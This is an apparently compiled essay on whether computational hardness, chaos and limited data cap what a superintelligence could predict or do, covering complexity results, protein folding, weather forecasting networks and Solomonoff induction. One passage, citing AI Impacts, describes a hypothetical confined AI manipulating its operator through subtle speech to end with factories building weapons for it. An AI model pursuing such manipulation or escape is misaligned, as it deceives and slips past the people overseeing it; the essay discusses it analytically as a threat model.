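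For harder problems, researchers often rely on assumptions. One is the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed about 25 years ago. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of yes-or-no choices meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the choices. The hypothesis is that even the best possible method takes time that grows exponentially with the number of choices. Hundreds of papers have used it to argue that other problems have no fast solution either.

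On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found an algorithm that counts the solutions in less than exponential time. The company checked the proof a day later in Lean, a language for verifying proofs by computer. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper, but that bound is still strong enough to refute the hypothesis.

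Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are helping to organise an independent review, but all three have warned people not to treat their involvement as certification. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Paturi said he was surprised at first, while Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis in public, felt vindicated. Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist at Santa Barbara, estimates that about 50 of his papers may become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. The results were still claims in December, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*. If they hold up, a barrier that many experts had treated as real for a quarter of a century never existed, but they wouldn't settle P versus NP or make every instance of 3-SAT easy.

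AI systems may also have proved that some shortcuts don't exist. The determinant and the permanent of a square grid of numbers both add up every product that can be made by taking one entry from each row and column, but the determinant gives half the products a minus sign. The signs make cancellations possible, so the determinant of a 100-by-100 grid takes about 330,000 multiplications, while the classic method for the permanent takes around 10^32 steps. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of a 1979 conjecture which implies that no general method using only arithmetic operations can compute the permanent efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checking programs, but found no public record of a full review by human mathematicians. Here too,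 the result covers a restricted set of methods, those that use only arithmetic operations.

### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. For decades, predicting the shape from the sequence looked hopeless. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10^47 possible shapes, too many to check. Simulating the motion of the atoms was also far too slow for most proteins. Yet real proteins often fold in less than a second, so they don't fold by trying every shape.

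DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, announced in 2020, avoided both the search and the simulation. It first aligns similar sequences from many organisms. Where two positions touch in the folded protein, a change at one often goes with a compensating change at the other, so the aligned sequences contain clues about which parts are close together. The network uses these clues to predict the structure. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* puts its accuracy at almost 90%, compared with at most 60% for earlier systems.

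The network had learned from laboratory measurements of protein structures. A laboratory usually has to purify a protein, crystallize it, and work out the positions of its atoms from how the crystals scatter X-rays. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* describes this as expensive, and one structure could take months or years. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of these structures, opened in 1971 with seven. When DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 nearly fifty years later, the archive held about 170,000.

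An unlimited reasoner would not have needed most of that work. The laws that govern atoms are well known, so it could have calculated the shapes of most proteins from their sequences, provided it also knew the conditions inside the cell. AlphaFold replaced that infeasible calculation with a model trained on half a century of observations. It did not refute any theorem about the difficulty of folding, since those theorems concern the hardest sequences anyone could construct. Evolution tends to eliminate proteins that don't fold reliably, which may be why the surviving ones are much easier to predict.

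Systems in 2026 can do much more. AlphaFold 2 struggled to predict how several proteins fit together, but DeepMind, Nvidia and a European institute have since added almost two million high-confidence predictions of such complexes to a public database. Biohub (2026), a research organisation, has released an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures. It says it used its models to design, in days of computation, proteins that bind to five targets in cancer and immunology, and then confirmed the binding in the laboratory.

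Teams still compete to predict the structures of complexes. The field's seventeenth international competition, held in Rome in late 2026, had events for predicting single proteins, immune complexes and protein–nucleic acid complexes, and for judging the quality of predicted structures. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Tianjin won several of these events with a system that runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best candidate. Such a system still needs a reliable way to tell good structures from bad ones.

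Predicting how a protein binds to a possible drug is much less reliable, and the main shortage seems to be data. The Protein Data Bank holds more than 200,000 structures, but by one participant's estimate only about 10,000 show a protein with a drug-like molecule. Five drug companies therefore let an open model called OpenFold3 train on 20,167 of their confidential structures. Inc. Russia reports that the share of 1,056 test cases the model predicted with high accuracy rose from about a third to more than half. The work hasn't been peer reviewed, and outsiders can't freely test the model. If the result holds, the extra structures made a large difference, but the model still missed high accuracy in nearly half the cases.

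General-purpose language models provide a rough test of what reasoning can do without specialised training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the models, using only reasoning and code, matched or beat specialised systems on most tasks tried but were clearly weaker at predicting a complete structure. About 11% of the designs tested in laboratories bound to their targets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, but a specialised tool had supplied the sequences for the designs. Some scientists suspect that the models partly reproduce their training data.

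*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tests how well coding agents predict structures within a fixed time. According to a machine-written summary published with the paper, the agents did reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, and much worse without it. They were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts. So on this task, at least, current systems still depend heavily on measurements that people have made.

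### Predictable at a larger scale

Sometimes there is no shortcut for predicting a system's detailed behaviour, but there is one for predicting a rougher description of it. Replacing the detail with such a description is called coarse-graining. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tried it on the elementary cellular automata in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004).

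Rule 146 is an example. A cell is on at the next step if it and both its neighbours are on, or if it is off and exactly one neighbour is on. From most starting rows this produces a disorderly pattern. But we can divide the row into blocks of three cells and call a block "full" if all three are on. Three adjacent cells can be on only if the five cells centred on them were on one step earlier, and the nine centred on them three steps earlier. So a block is full after three steps only if it and the blocks on either side were full at the start. The blocks follow a simple rule of their own. After 3n steps, a block is full exactly when it and its n neighbours on each side all began full, so we can tell which blocks will be full without running the steps in between.

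Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. These include rule 110, which can carry out any computation, so no program can settle certain questions about its fine detail. Rule 30 was one of the 16 exceptions. Israeli and Goldenfeld couldn't tell whether it has no coarse description or their search, which was limited to small blocks, had missed it.

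A coarse description leaves out detail. If the cells of rule 146 start at random, the chance that a given block is full after 30 steps is about 1 in 9 × 10^18, so the prediction "not full" is almost certain to be right but gives very little information. *The Structure of Opacity* compares this kind of loss to that of a subway map, which is excellent for getting across the city but useless for finding the hills. Whether a coarse model counts as a solution depends on the question. A model of a gas that ignores individual molecules is enough for an engineer who wants the pressure, but not for somebody who needs the position of one molecule.

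### Does computational difficulty bar powerful AI?

The technologist Ramez Naam has used computational difficulty to argue against a rapid rise of superintelligence. He notes that many real problems become much harder as they grow, and that some important cases of protein folding become exponentially harder. If designing an intelligence is like this, each improvement will be harder than the last. By his figures, if the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

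*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, replies that the AI could copy itself and get a successor 100% as intelligent. The general argument behind Naam's example is roughly that most useful tasks are computationally hard, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger versions of them than its rivals can. It therefore gains only slightly more, and the long-term effects are small. Gwern thinks every step of this argument is doubtful or false.

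The hardness results usually concern exact answers to the worst cases, which are seldom needed in practice. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Ruling out the last small improvement can take much of the work. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden that a delivery company could have used immediately. By June, other researchers had shown that no route could be more than 0.01% shorter, but proving that his was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer, according to Eurasia Review.

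An agent can also change the problem to an easier one. For example, a warehouse robot that finds it hard to recognise its surroundings can follow lines painted on the floor. Alternatively, an agent can use more resources. Complexity theory describes how the work grows with the size of the problem, but it leaves out the speed of the machine and the quality of the code, either of which can differ between two agents by a factor of thousands. The number of agents matters too. Gwern thinks that millions or billions of AI systems, each no cleverer than a person, would still change the world radically.

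He also argues that small advantages can be enough, especially in competition. He compares the chess program Komodo, rated 3358, with Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at 2882. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% in a single game. If there were no draws, Komodo would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

Chess also shows why a missing shortcut may not matter much. A perfect table of every position is possible in principle but would be astronomically large, and nobody has found a compact replacement. *The Structure of Opacity* describes a network that DeepMind trained to judge positions without searching ahead. With 270 million parameters, it reached a blitz rating of about 2900 on the site Lichess, but was still weaker than the program whose judgements it had learned from. The essay takes this as evidence that no method using much less computation can replace the search.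 Both essays can be right, because a program that searches imperfectly already beats every human player.

Gwern's case is strong against the claim that complexity theory alone would keep AI near the human level, but it doesn't show that every hard problem has a workaround. Recovering the live switches from noisy examples appears to be hard in typical cases as well as the worst ones, and approximation doesn't help because an almost correct set of switches predicts the bulb no better than chance. No amount of computation would reveal how a panel wired by coin tosses behaves at untested settings. Gwern concludes only that complexity theory is a poor guide to what AI can do, and that anyone who wants to set firmer limits would have to look at how efficiently a system learns from data and what other resources it can get.

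His own example of codebreaking shows why those resources matter. He points out that the US National Security Agency has often read encrypted messages without solving the mathematical problem that protects them. It has tapped cables, tampered with computers in the post and obtained keys by court order or break-in. These methods get the missing information without the calculation, but they work only for someone with access to the cable, the computer or the key.

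## Chaotic systems: limits on prediction and on control

A ball bouncing between round posts leaves each post at the same angle at which it arrived. With this simple rule, a laptop could compute a thousand bounces in an instant. But nobody can predict where a real ball will be after thirty bounces, because nobody can measure exactly where it started, and every bounce magnifies the error.

Physicists call a system chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. The obstacle to predicting such a system is the measurement of its starting state, which unlimited computation cannot improve, rather than the length of the computation, as it was with rule 30.

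### The prediction horizon

Suppose a forecaster knows the starting state of a system to within an error δ. If errors grow at a steady exponential rate λ, then after a time t the error is

δ e^(λt).

The rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. With λ = 0.7 per day, for example, errors double about once a day, because e^0.7 is close to 2. Now let Δ be the largest error the forecaster can accept. The forecast fails at the time T when the error reaches Δ, so δ e^(λT) = Δ. Dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives

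T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

If Δ is as large as the system's ordinary variation, T is the prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than a guess from long-run averages. The formula is approximate because λ is an average, and errors may grow faster or slower than that for a while.

The prediction horizon grows only with the logarithm of the precision of the starting measurement. Measuring the start ten times more accurately adds about 2.3/λ to the horizon, whether the improvement is from centimetres to millimetres or from nanometres to tenths of a nanometre. Heninger and Johnson think the history of weather forecasting may show this pattern, because forecasts have improved at a roughly constant pace while the computing power used for them has grown exponentially.

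Ganguly (2025) claims in *Dual Computational Horizons* that no computing agent can in general work out its own prediction horizon, but he only sketches a proof. In practice, an agent can estimate the horizon by recording how quickly its forecasts go wrong, as weather services do.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applied this reasoning to a simplified game of pinball. Three round posts of radius R stand in a triangle, with gaps of length L between them. The table is flat and frictionless, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the posts for as long as possible.

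Let b be the distance by which the ball's path misses the centre of a post. The ball strikes the post at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. Now imagine a second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance db to one side. It strikes at an angle that differs by

dθ = db / (R cos θ).

A bounce doubles this difference because the angles of arrival and departure both change, so the two paths leave the post at an angle of 2dθ to each other. By the next post they are at least 2L dθ apart. Since cos θ is never more than 1, the distance between them has grown from db to at least (2L/R) db.

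With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the distance grows at least fivefold at each bounce. If it starts at 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, then after 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of at least 5¹², or about 244 million, to at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a post, so if one ball hit a post in the centre, the other would miss it.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2.4 cm |
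|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2.0 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.3 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom's width) | 12.0 |
| 0.0001 nanometres | 16.3 |

Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely lets the player predict only about 4.3 more bounces, because each further bounce requires log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 more bits about that position. The rule stays the same length however far ahead the player wants to predict, but the measurement must keep getting more precise.

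AI Impacts says that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes it impossible to place the ball more precisely than an atom's width. That limit seems too strict for something as heavy as a steel ball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the principle alone would allow prediction of roughly 22 bounces. Vibration, heat and imperfections in the posts would spoil the prediction much sooner, but the number of predictable bounces would be limited even without them.

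### When better measurement stops helping

The "butterfly effect" usually means the kind of chaos that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described in 1963, which is also found in pinball. In principle, this kind of chaos sets no final limit on how far ahead we can predict. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) points out that a smaller starting error always allows a longer forecast, even if the effort required soon becomes absurdly large.

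In 1969 Lorenz argued that some flows can't be predicted beyond a finite horizon, however small the starting error is. The atmosphere contains motions of every size, from gusts to jet streams, and small ones change faster than large ones. A tiny error quickly spoils the forecast of a small eddy, then spreads to larger eddies and eventually to whole weather systems. The horizon stays finite if smaller errors grow fast enough.

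Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from large weather patterns to patterns twice their size. In a standard theory of turbulence, the same step takes about 0.63 times as long whenever the size is halved. An error that started at an infinitely small scale would then reach the top after

5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + …) ≈ 13.5 days.

If a forecaster could already measure patterns about a thousand times smaller than the large ones, measuring everything below that scale perfectly would extend the forecast by only three hours. In pinball, by contrast, each thousandfold improvement in precision adds another 4.3 bounces.

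Nobody has proved that real fluids behave this way. *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* connects the question to the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, and to an unclaimed million-dollar mathematics prize. The equations also leave out the random motion of molecules. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) notes that this motion starts to matter for very small disturbances, so a complete forecast would have to include noise that no equation predicts.

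### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Meteorologists have long believed that day-by-day weather forecasts cannot work beyond about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the figure to a 1966 study by Jule Charney and colleagues, in which errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. Later estimates are a little longer. One study found that cutting today's errors in the starting conditions to a tenth would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Experiments that run a detailed model twice from almost the same starting state give a limit of about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

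Practical forecasts haven't reached that limit. Heninger and Johnson put the current horizon at about ten days. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), explain that tiny errors first grow in storms and rain clouds, scrambling the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours, and then spread to larger scales. But the errors in the starting conditions of today's forecasts are big enough to disturb large weather systems directly. By one estimate, they would have to shrink to about a tenth of their present size before the small-scale growth dominated. Until then, better measurements should still lengthen forecasts.

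Companies and weather centres now train neural networks on about 40 years of reconstructed past weather, and on many measures these networks beat the best physics-based models for forecasts of up to about ten days. An earlier estimate put the data needed for this at around 10³⁰ years. According to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), that estimate assumed a forecaster would look for a past day that closely matched today and see what followed. Neural networks can work with far less data because they learn a general rule for how one state leads to the next, and can apply what happened in one region to another.

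Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, to search for better starting states for weather forecasts. They ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and worked backwards through the network to find small changes to the starting state that would have reduced the error. They repeated this for 732 starting times in 2020. The adjusted starting states cut the ten-day error by 86% on average, and in a smaller set of longer runs the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days. The changes were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state.

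The method needs the later weather to find the right starting state, so nobody can use it to forecast the weather a month ahead. Vonich and Hakim present it as evidence that such starting states exist, and say that finding them in advance is an open problem.

Some of the changes probably made up for GraphCast's own faults. When the team gave the adjusted starts to Pangu-Weather, a different network, the error after four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. A follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), supports this. Vonich and Hakim left the starting state alone and adjusted the network instead, which improved the forecasts by a similar amount. They then adjusted both, but kept a change to the starting state only if it also helped Pangu-Weather. This reduced the gap between the two networks' improvements from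 64% to 10%. The filtered starts may be closer to the true state of the atmosphere, but finding them still requires knowing the later weather.

These networks may also be unsuitable for studying the limit at all. Selz and Craig gave six of them, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual error. In a detailed physics-based model, such differences grew rapidly around storms. None of the networks reproduced this growth in a physically consistent way. In some, the differences grew slowly, as though there were no final limit on predicting the atmosphere. In others, they grew fast because of numerical noise, and in some cases the growth depended on which type of processor ran the network. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four networks designed to produce a range of possible forecasts.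 In these too, errors spread from small scales to large ones, but the networks did not reproduce the fast early growth well.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the networks' accuracy and the missing butterfly effect have the same cause: the training data leave out small, fast motions. They tested this on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on widely spaced snapshots of the slow variables forecast those variables well and showed no butterfly effect. When the team trained networks on everything, a similar effect appeared and the forecasts became about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. The version that moves forward a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the version that moves an hour at a time for only 2.0. (Some of that drop may come from running the network 24 times as often, which gives its own mistakes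 more chances to build up.)

Vonich and Hakim suggest another reading, in which small-scale errors have only a weak effect on large weather patterns and the networks' insensitivity to them is realistic. We can't yet tell which view is correct, because a network that never learned about the small motions can't be used to test how much they matter. The two-week limit is still a well-supported but unproven estimate, and no one has yet beaten it with a forecast made in advance.

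### From limited prediction to limited skill

Heninger and Johnson use chaos to argue that even a superintelligence would be unable to do some things well. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Doing many tasks well requires predicting what each possible choice would lead to.
2. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow until detailed prediction fails.
3. Some uncertainty always remains, because no measurement is perfect.
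4. So tasks that depend on predicting chaotic systems in detail have a low ceiling, and more intelligence brings little improvement.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives an example of a plan that chaos would rule out. In some stories, a confined AI says something to its operator that slightly changes the operator's tone of voice in the next conversation, which sets off a long chain of events that ends with factories building weapons for the AI. No intelligence could plan such a chain from the start, because the outcome would depend on a chaotic system at some point along the way.

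The claims about prediction are solid for any system known to be chaotic, but how much of the world they cover is less clear. AI Impacts is confident that the weather and solar storms are chaotic, and suspects that chaos affects traffic, food webs and markets. A chaotic system may also change too slowly for its chaos to matter to people. The currents of rock beneath the Earth's crust may be chaotic, but errors in predicting them would probably take at least 100,000 years to grow much.

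The human brain is the most important uncertain case. Single neurons and small networks of neurons behave chaotically in some conditions and not in others. Where they are chaotic, errors typically grow within a second, so even a near-perfect copy of someone's brain could soon behave differently from the original. If it did, a superintelligence couldn't rehearse a conversation with a simulated person and count on the real one to give the same replies. Heninger and Johnson say it isn't known whether the brain as a whole amplifies tiny uncertainties like this, and they accept that people are often predictable in other respects.

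The weakest step in the argument is from limits on prediction to limits on skill. People live in the same chaotic world as a superintelligence would, and they have still crossed oceans and landed on the Moon. If the prevalence of chaos were enough to make planning fail, those achievements would have been impossible too. Showing that a superintelligence would gain little over people would require showing that people have already found most of the world's predictable patterns. Nobody has shown this, and continued progress in science suggests it is false.

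### Steering without a long forecast

An agent that can keep watching and correcting doesn't need to predict far ahead. Suppose the pinball player had a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre and could nudge the ball between bounces. From a single look, the player could predict only three or four bounces. Even a player who placed the ball with atomic precision would lose track of it after 12 bounces without further correction. But at the angles assumed earlier, the camera's error would grow to only about half a millimetre after one bounce, so the player could look again, correct the path, and repeat this for as long as the camera and the nudges were good enough.

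To predict 100 bounces in advance, the player would need about 230 extra bits of information about the starting position, which no instrument could provide. Keeping the ball under control for 100 bounces takes roughly the same amount of information in total, but the player can collect it gradually, at 2.3 bits per bounce. Chaos can even make control easier, because a system that magnifies small errors also magnifies small pushes, so steering it may take little force.

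A controller can steady some systems without measuring them. A pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over, but it stays upright if its pivot shakes up and down fast enough. The same method works on a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another and a standard example of a chaotic system.

But steering a chaotic system usually requires continued access to it. An agent that loses the ability either to observe the system or to act on it can only forecast its behavior a short time ahead. The weather, for example, can be partly controlled through methods such as cloud seeding, but AI Impacts notes that anyone trying to control it would have to adjust their actions every day as new errors grew. Opponents who can observe and respond faster may also cancel out a cleverer agent's efforts.

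Avoiding chaos is often easier than predicting or controlling it. Professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, then aim for a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to them. They keep the ball away from the bumpers as much as possible, because skill counts for less there. Similarly, people build roofs, which keep out the rain whether or not anyone predicted it.

An agent can also forecast averages instead of particular events. We can predict that January in Paris will be colder than July, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on a given day next year. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, found the same division in neural networks. They ran nine weather networks for two simulated years. Several broke down, but the most stable, Microsoft's Aurora, kept producing realistic weather with the right seasons.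 It did so even after the team started it from a picture of a cat. This output can't forecast particular days, but it may still be a good guide to typical weather.

Heninger and Johnson agree that averages are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might be better than people at finding them. But they point out that in some chaotic systems the averages drift unpredictably, and in others the long-run behaviour depends on how the system started. A forecaster might then be wrong about the range of likely outcomes as well as the actual outcome.

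Finally, a small edge can add up over many rounds, as it did for the chess program Komodo. Someone who correctly predicts events that are close to coin flips 55% of the time has about a 99.9% chance of coming out ahead over 1,000 independent even-money bets of the same size. The edge would matter much less in a situation that came up only once.

### Short-term and long-term goals

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who also worked on the switch-panel experiments, argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that the value of greater intelligence depends on how far ahead an agent has to plan. They present their claims as more likely true than false, not as proven. As AI Impacts summarises the argument, detailed prediction is possible for short-term goals, so great intelligence helps a lot. For long-term goals, even the best planners have to rely on rules of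 thumb, and extra skill stops helping at a lower level. A superintelligent AI running a company might then have no advantage over a human chief executive with AI advisers for the short-term work.

Barak and Edelman cite Swedish data showing that doctors, lawyers and economists scored higher on cognitive ability, on average, than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They infer that intelligence matters less in jobs with longer time horizons.

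AI Impacts doubts this for two reasons. Good rules of thumb are hard to find and apply, so long-term work may still take great skill even if each extra bit of intelligence brings less benefit. Chief executives also need other qualities, and if companies accept slightly less intelligence in exchange for more charisma, the Swedish figures would look the same. The figures show who gets each job, not how much better a more intelligent person would do it. They cover only the human range, so they are weak evidence about a system far outside it.

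AI Impacts concludes that people with AI advisers probably couldn't compete with a superintelligence, although chaos may make the gap smaller than many expect. How far ahead an event lies is only a rough guide to how hard it is to predict. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead, but no one can predict the twentieth bounce of a pinball a few seconds ahead. A long-term plan can succeed if it depends mainly on predictable things or can be corrected along the way.

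### A ceiling is not a lead

How well a task can be done is a separate question from how much better a superintelligence would do it than people. AI Impacts compares three games. In noughts and crosses, most people already play perfectly, so there is no room to improve. In chess there is a lot of room, and computers have been better than the best human players since 1997. In pinball, neither people nor machines can plan through a long series of bounces, but a machine could still score more by reacting faster and keeping the ball out of the chaotic parts of the table.

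A strict limit on one prediction doesn't imply a strict limit on the whole task, and even a small improvement in that prediction may be valuable. Suppose the weather can be usefully forecast at most 15 days ahead, and everyone's forecasts currently reach ten. A superintelligence could gain only five days, and it might need better instruments to get them. But if nobody else had those five days, it could buy gas before other traders knew a cold spell was coming, or move ships out of a storm's path before its rivals knew about the storm.

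## How much could be inferred from very little data

Physicists needed centuries of measurements to get from falling apples to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time. In a short story, *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that an ideal reasoner would need almost none of those measurements. He imagines a "Bayesian superintelligence" connected to a webcam that shows an apple falling. He writes that by the third frame it would have invented general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though it might rank Newton's mechanics higher. It might even guess the theory from the first frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

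### The story and its premises

In the story, stars all over the galaxy brighten and dim, one each second, sending Earth one bit at a time. They stop after about seven weeks, having sent 4,194,304 bits, which seem to form a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns. The next grid arrives ten years later. By then researchers have two main theories, that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space or that it encodes a cellular automaton. The first 128 bits of the second grid are strong evidence against the automaton theory. After the third grid, physicists have to make a major change to their equations, and from the fifth onwards the grids look almost exactly as expected.

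Yudkowsky argues from the premises that the laws of physics are short, that a picture contains a great many bits, and that people use very few of those bits. He says a clever civilisation with ten years to study each frame would think of general relativity, so a superintelligence would too. Some of the work needs no data, since the mathematician Bernhard Riemann developed the geometry of curved spaces long before Einstein used it.

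He accepts that there are limits to what can be inferred from data. For example, one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. But he thinks these limits are far above anything people achieve, and he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that a superintelligence wouldn't come close to them either.

The story also shows the limits of reasoning without new data. The best minds on Earth worked for ten years without ruling out the automaton theory, and most of the evidence against it came from two minutes of new data.

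### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky's standard for ideal inference is Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The ideal agent AIXI uses it to predict what it will observe.

Suppose someone feeds a computer a random program by tossing a coin for each bit. Let M(x) be the probability that the output begins with the sequence x. Then

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. (To avoid double counting, the sum leaves out programs that merely add unused bits to a shorter one.) After seeing x, the method gives the next symbol a the probability M(xa)/M(x). Short programs dominate the sum, so the method expects whatever the shortest explanations of the data predict.

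The method has a guaranteed limit on its errors, which is easiest to prove for a sequence with no randomness. Suppose a program of K bits produces the true sequence. That program alone contributes 2^(−K) to M(x) at every stage, so M(x) can never fall below 2^(−K). Each time the method gives the symbol that actually comes next a probability of one half or less, M(x) falls by at least half, so this can happen at most K times. If a 1,000-bit program produces the whole sequence, it can happen at most 1,000 times, even if the sequence never ends.

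When the source is itself random, the relevant error is the gap between the true probability of the next symbol and the predicted one. For a sequence of 0s and 1s, let Sₙ be the expected square of this gap at the nth prediction. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives Solomonoff's result as

S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + … ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K ≈ 0.347 K,

where K is now the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. For K = 1,000 the total is at most about 347. This is a sum of squares, so it isn't a count of mistakes. A gap of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the total, and the method could on average be that far out about 34,700 times.

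*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives a more general version that allows any number of symbols and measures error by the gap between the square roots of the probabilities. Its limit is K ln 2, or about 693 for a 1,000-bit source. The two limits differ only because the two versions measure error differently.

Hutter also shows that no other reasonable choice of prior gives a much better guarantee, and that for most sources even the ideal method cannot avoid a number of errors proportional to K, the complexity of the source.

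### What the guarantee leaves out

K is the length of a complete description of whatever produces the data. For a webcam video of an apple, that description includes the apple, the lighting and the camera as well as the laws of physics. The apple's shape and markings may take far more bits to describe than all the laws.

Most of the errors may come early, though. Hutter considers a sequence that repeats one typical image, which takes about a million bits to describe. He calls the general bound useless here because it allows almost a million errors. A second bound depends only on what the observer still doesn't know, and allows only a handful of errors after the first image. This helps Yudkowsky's case, because an observer could predict the second and third frames of a video with few errors once the first has revealed the scene.

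The guarantee limits the total error but not when the errors occur, so no fixed number of observations ensures that the next prediction will be accurate. In an example from Hutter, the method is given a very long record of daily sunrises. It would assign a higher probability to the sun failing to rise on day 1,048,576 than on a typical day nearby, because that number is 2^20 and so has a short description.

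Predicting a stream of data well doesn't guarantee correct predictions about anything outside it. A method that predicted every pixel of a falling apple might still fail to predict how Mercury moves. The method also needn't settle on one theory, because Newton's and Einstein's theories predict the same pixels, and a mixture of the two predicts them just as well.

Solomonoff induction only predicts, and a wrong prediction doesn't change what comes next. AIXI extends it to choosing actions by adding a reward to maximise and a way of planning ahead. As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI explores when it expects the knowledge to bring more reward later, and stops once it is certain enough. Its choices, like its predictions, are the best possible only on average across all computable environments.

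Programs can only approximate the method, and Hutter calls the practical versions crude. He also says the method's predictions from very short sequences can be almost arbitrary, because they depend on the programming language used to measure length. He proposes giving the method all existing science as extra input, so that what matters is how much a theory adds to what is already known.

### Three frames of an apple

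A full high-definition frame contains about 50 million bits before compression, far more than any estimate of the number needed to write down the laws of physics. But most of those bits describe the colours of the apple and the background. The apple's height in three frames, measured to the nearest of the frame's 1,080 rows, takes up only about 30 bits.

Those 30 bits do show that the apple is accelerating. Suppose it starts from rest, the camera takes 30 frames a second, and each pixel covers a millimetre. By the second frame the apple has fallen about 5 millimetres, and by the third about 22. If each height is accurate to half a millimetre, the calculated acceleration could be off by up to about 20%.

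General relativity would change the fall far less than that. Near the Earth's surface, its corrections to Newton's theory are of the order of

GM / (Rc²) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰,

where G is Newton's gravitational constant, M and R are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. Over a fall of 5 metres, 7 parts in 10¹⁰ is about 3.5 nanometres. The millimetre pixel is nearly 300,000 times larger, and a webcam that took in the whole fall would have pixels several millimetres wide. Over the 22 millimetres of the first three frames, the correction is about a seventh of the width of an atom.

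| What a camera would have to detect in a 5-metre fall | Size | In 1 mm pixels |
|---|---|---|
| The fall itself | 5 m | 5,000 |
| Gravity weakening with height, as Newton's law requires | About 1 micrometre | 0.001 |
| The relativistic correction | About 3.5 nanometres | 0.000004 |
| The pull of a second apple half a metre away | About 0.01 nanometres | 0.00000001 |

Software can often locate an object to within less than one pixel by averaging many readings. Reaching 3.5 nanometres this way would take roughly 80 billion readings with independent errors. Even then, the observer couldn't distinguish most of the correction from a very slightly different strength of gravity, because they don't know the exact strength in advance.

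An effect of the same size is easy to measure with the right instrument. A clock on the Earth's surface loses about 60 microseconds a day compared with one far out in space, and atomic clocks can detect much smaller differences.

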